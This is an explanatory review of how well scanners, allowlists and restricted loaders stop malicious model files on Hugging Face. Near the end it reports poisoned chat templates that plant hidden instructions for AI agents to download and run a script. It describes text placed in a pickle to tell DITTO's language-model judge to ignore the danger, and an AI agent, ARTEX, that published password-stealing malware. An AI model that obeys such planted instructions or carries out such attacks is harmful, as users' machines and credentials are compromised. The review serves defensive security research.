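Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in their sample of popular repositories and found that every one was harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images. Their files use `getattr`, a function that fetches part of an object by name, to rebuild the model. The blocklist includes `getattr` because an attacker can use it to reach a forbidden function.

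An "unsafe" label can still be correct. Malicious models seldom become popular, so a sample of popular models will contain few real threats. But most people download popular models, so most of the "unsafe" labels that users see may be false alarms.

### How to count a "suspicious" import

Qin and colleagues also tested Picklescan on a benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. It flagged every malicious file it managed to read, which looks hard to reconcile with PickleCloak's finding that Picklescan missed 98% of the gadgets in that paper.

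Much of the difference comes from the middle verdict, "suspicious", which Qin and colleagues counted as an alarm and the PickleCloak researchers apparently counted as a miss. The two studies also used different malicious files, and the newer benchmark doesn't appear to include PickleCloak's full set of gadgets.

The choice also changes the false alarm rate. When "suspicious" imports were included, Picklescan flagged 28.7% of the harmless files it could read. Pradhan and colleagues, who evidently left them out when they ran Picklescan on their own machine, reported no false alarms on 3,000 harmless files. That result was likely because they had chosen files that Hugging Face's scanners had already marked as safe. Picklescan can therefore seem to miss nearly all malicious files or to flag far too many harmless ones, depending on whether a study counts "suspicious" imports.

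Neither way of counting helps with files that Picklescan cannot read. The benchmark included seven such files, which used loading paths from the PickleCloak study. Qin and colleagues left them out of the miss rate, which they calculated only over files that produced a verdict. Counting the seven as misses would raise the rate from zero to 7.6%.

The extra alarms take a lot of work to check. Kellas and colleagues describe a language model from flair, a text-processing library, that had been downloaded more than a million times and that Hugging Face's scanner had flagged for suspicious imports. To establish that it was harmless, they reviewed the operations in its pickle and then read flair's source code to see whether the library needed them. A bank that adopts three models a year could do this, but most users could not. JFrog argues that large numbers of false alarms weaken the effect of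 the real ones. It was introducing its own scanner at the time, but the figures support its argument.

### Fickling's allowlist

If unknown imports are the problem, a scanner could use a better list of permitted imports and refuse all others. Hugging Face proposed a similar system in its documentation, with a file of approved imports and a warning for any model that used others.

Fickling, the scanner from Trail of Bits, has an allowlist of imports. The company examined 3,000 pickle files from top repositories on Hugging Face and found that most used the same few imports, so even a short allowlist could cover most popular models. Trail of Bits reports that in its own test, Fickling caught all the malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones. Qin and colleagues, however, found that it flagged 99.5% of harmless files.

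The two tests probably used different parts of Fickling. Its PyPI page describes a machine-learning mode that checks imports against an allowlist drawn from machine-learning libraries. The program's readme, *fickling 0.1.11*, also describes a general check for malicious pickles. According to Qin and colleagues, Fickling's default list permits only a few built-in Python types, such as `set` and `bool`. That list differs from the machine-learning one, and almost no PyTorch model could pass a check against it.

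| Test by | Part of Fickling | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | Machine-learning allowlist | 1% | 100% |
| Qin and colleagues | Probably the general check | 99.5% | 98.8% of those it could read |
| Pradhan and colleagues | General check | 94% (2,834 of 3,000) | 100% |

The 99.5% is therefore a poor guide to what an allowlist made for models can do. The 1% also needs caution, because Trail of Bits took its clean test files from the same site as the files used to build the list, and made the malicious ones itself. A library released last month may need imports that nobody has reviewed yet.

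When Fickling blocks a harmless model, users can add the missing import to the allowlist. According to the readme, they should first make sure that the import cannot run an attacker's code, which is hard for someone who only wants to load a model. They can also ask Fickling's developers to review the import. Checkmarx, which rejects blocklists, also doubts allowlists because it considers a safe one too complex to build and not flexible enough for models of this kind.

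An allowlist also depends on the code that enforces it. Miggo's *CVE 2026 14535* describes a flaw in Fickling's general check, one step of which was supposed to compare imports with the machine-learning allowlist. That step skipped every import because an earlier step had marked them all as already reported. A pickle could then use any standard Python module missing from Fickling's blocklist and still be rated "likely safe".

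### Loaders that refuse unknown imports

A restricted loader applies an allowlist while it loads the file. This removes the weakness behind nullifAI, because the same program reads and checks the pickle. With a broken pickle, the loader would stop at the forbidden import before reaching the invalid instruction.

The drawback of PyTorch's restricted loader, its weights-only mode, is that it refuses many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues compared its allowlist with the imports in 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed an import the loader would reject. People had downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

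All these refusals came from 36 imports, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy. A developer can review 36 functions, whereas the number of possible gadgets has no obvious limit. An allowlist that is too short is also easier to notice than a gap in a blocklist, because a harmless model fails to load and somebody complains. The gap may stay hidden until an attacker uses it.

JFrog warned that strict allowlists tempt developers to disable them, and people do often respond to a refusal by switching the protection off. The developers of flair did this inside their library, so anyone who loads a flair model with the library's own function loses the protection, perhaps without knowing it. Pradhan and colleagues note that Ultralytics, which makes many YOLO models, also requires unrestricted loading for some of them.

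Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to avoid this by making a separate allowlist for each library. It analyses the library's source code to find which classes its models contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them. When somebody loads a model from that library, PickleBall allows only those imports. A flair model can then use flair's functions without making them available to every other pickle.

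In the researchers' test, PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of 252 harmless ones. It refused the other 51, or 20.2%. On the same models, PyTorch's loader accepted 22% fewer than PickleBall did. The lower refusal rate of 15.4% for PyTorch's loader came from a different sample, so it isn't directly comparable. Qin and colleagues report that 36 of PickleBall's failures were YOLO models, which need risky functions like `getattr`. An allowlist that excludes `getattr` to hinder attackers therefore also stops YOLO models from loading.

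PickleBall also needs somebody to supply the library's source code and name the type of model. A company that uses five libraries can manage this, but Pradhan and colleagues considered it impractical for a hub with millions of models and left PickleBall out of their tests.

### An attack on allowlists

Pradhan and colleagues did find a way past PyTorch's allowlist. Their ShadowPickle attack, published in July 2026, has three variants, and they made 1,000 malicious models with each. PyTorch's restricted loader stopped all 2,000 models from two variants but only 39 of the 1,000 from the third. None of the five scanners on Hugging Face flagged an example of the third variant, although the site's Picklescan marked examples of the other two as suspicious.

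The third variant works only if the victim has already installed a package from the attacker, for example by following the instructions that come with the model. This is plausible because some models need extra packages. The researchers found 31 files listing packages to install among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories. But a Python package can run its own code, so an attacker who gets a victim to install one can compromise them without using a pickle.

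ShadowPickle is therefore more relevant to the trust people place in packages than to the choice between a blocklist and an allowlist. An allowlist works only if a permitted name still refers to the code its developers reviewed. Pradhan and colleagues suggest checking the local Python installation for tampering before a model loads, and recommend that hubs scan the lists of required packages as well as the models.

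### Judging how a pickle uses an import

All of these lists classify imports by name, while DITTO, Qin and colleagues' scanner, checks how the pickle uses them. For example, a YOLO model may call `getattr` to fetch the method that runs its object detector, which is a normal part of rebuilding the model, but a pickle that uses `getattr` to reach a function that runs operating-system commands is probably an attack.

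DITTO first opens the model with the framework's own code, so it finds the same pickle that the framework would load. It then steps through the opcodes without executing any risky import or call, and puts a placeholder on the stack where the result would have been. It records which function would have received which arguments. DITTO then discards the routine steps, which reduces the average record from 2,995 entries to 404, and passes the rest to a language model, which checks whether the actions are consistent with rebuilding a model.

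On the benchmark of 1,051 files, DITTO read every file, caught all 92 malicious ones and flagged an average of seven harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 0.7%. If the benchmark rates held for the 9,544 pickle files the researchers found in popular repositories, DITTO would raise about 70 false alarms and Picklescan more than 2,700. DITTO takes about four seconds a file, compared with a fifth of a second for Picklescan, but a hub could probably accept that.

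The result depends heavily on the language model. These figures come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DITTO made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but with GPT-4.1 nano, a small, older model from OpenAI, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Those 24 were demonstrations that did something harmless, such as printing a message through an operating-system command. Missing them still matters, because an attacker could make such a file harmful just by changing the command, and the nullifAI models looked like demonstrations too.

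Even DeepSeek's explanation described harmless behaviour in seven of its 20 false alarms over three runs, contradicting its verdict of "likely malicious". Attackers can also target the language model by putting text in the pickle that tells it to ignore the danger. DITTO caught this attack when the researchers tried it, but they call the test preliminary and concede that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

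Qin and colleagues built both DITTO and the benchmark used to test it, and their study did not include a large collection of files designed to evade DITTO, like the one PickleCloak created for Picklescan. The low false alarm rate is good evidence that context helps with harmless models. The perfect detection rate is less certain, since attackers can also test their files against DITTO.

### Safetensors and its limits

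Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, removes the need for this kind of judgement. A safetensors file begins with a description of each array of weights, including its name, size and position, and the rest is numbers. It has no opcodes or imports, so there is nothing for a blocklist or an allowlist to check. Even though Trail of Bits has its own pickle scanner, it advises people to use safetensors and avoid pickle altogether.

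Safer formats are less flexible than pickle. A researcher who has saved custom Python objects with a model must store them elsewhere, and Kellas and colleagues report that converting between formats can cause compatibility problems. Uploaders also often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, so a converted repository may still contain pickle files.

Safetensors protects only the weights, but a model repository usually contains other files that affect what happens on the user's computer. In November 2026, researchers reported three malicious campaigns that did not depend on pickle.

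Two of them involved GGUF, a format for running language models on personal computers. Like safetensors, GGUF holds data and no pickle. Düzgün scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two attackers. Each contained a poisoned chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. The templates added instructions that the user could not see. In three models, the instructions were for AI agents to download and run a script. In the other two, they made the model begin its answers with a command that, if the user ran it, would start malware hidden at the end of the model file.

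A safetensors file could not have carried the malware in this way, because the loader rejects a file with extra bytes at the end. But models in safetensors format also have chat templates, usually in a separate file, and an attacker could poison those just as easily.

The figure of more than 2,400 victims in Düzgün's title counts downloads across the two campaigns, and he acknowledges that the number of people may be lower. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the two models with hidden malware accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. Their uploader added the malicious template only on 26 November, so anyone who downloaded them earlier had the malware on disk but nothing to trigger it.

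The third campaign came from ARTEX, an AI agent that somebody was using to attack computer systems. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports JFrog's findings. On 24 November, the agent published a fake Llama model with Python files that stole passwords and keys. The files ran if a user let the loading software execute code from the repository, a setting that some legitimate models require. The agent tested the model on its own machine and so published its own keys.

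This first model also contained two malicious pickles, which PyTorch's default loader would have blocked. Five hours later, the same account published a second model, which had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Neither safetensors nor a restricted loader would have protected a user who allowed the second model to run its code, because the theft did not involve loading weights.
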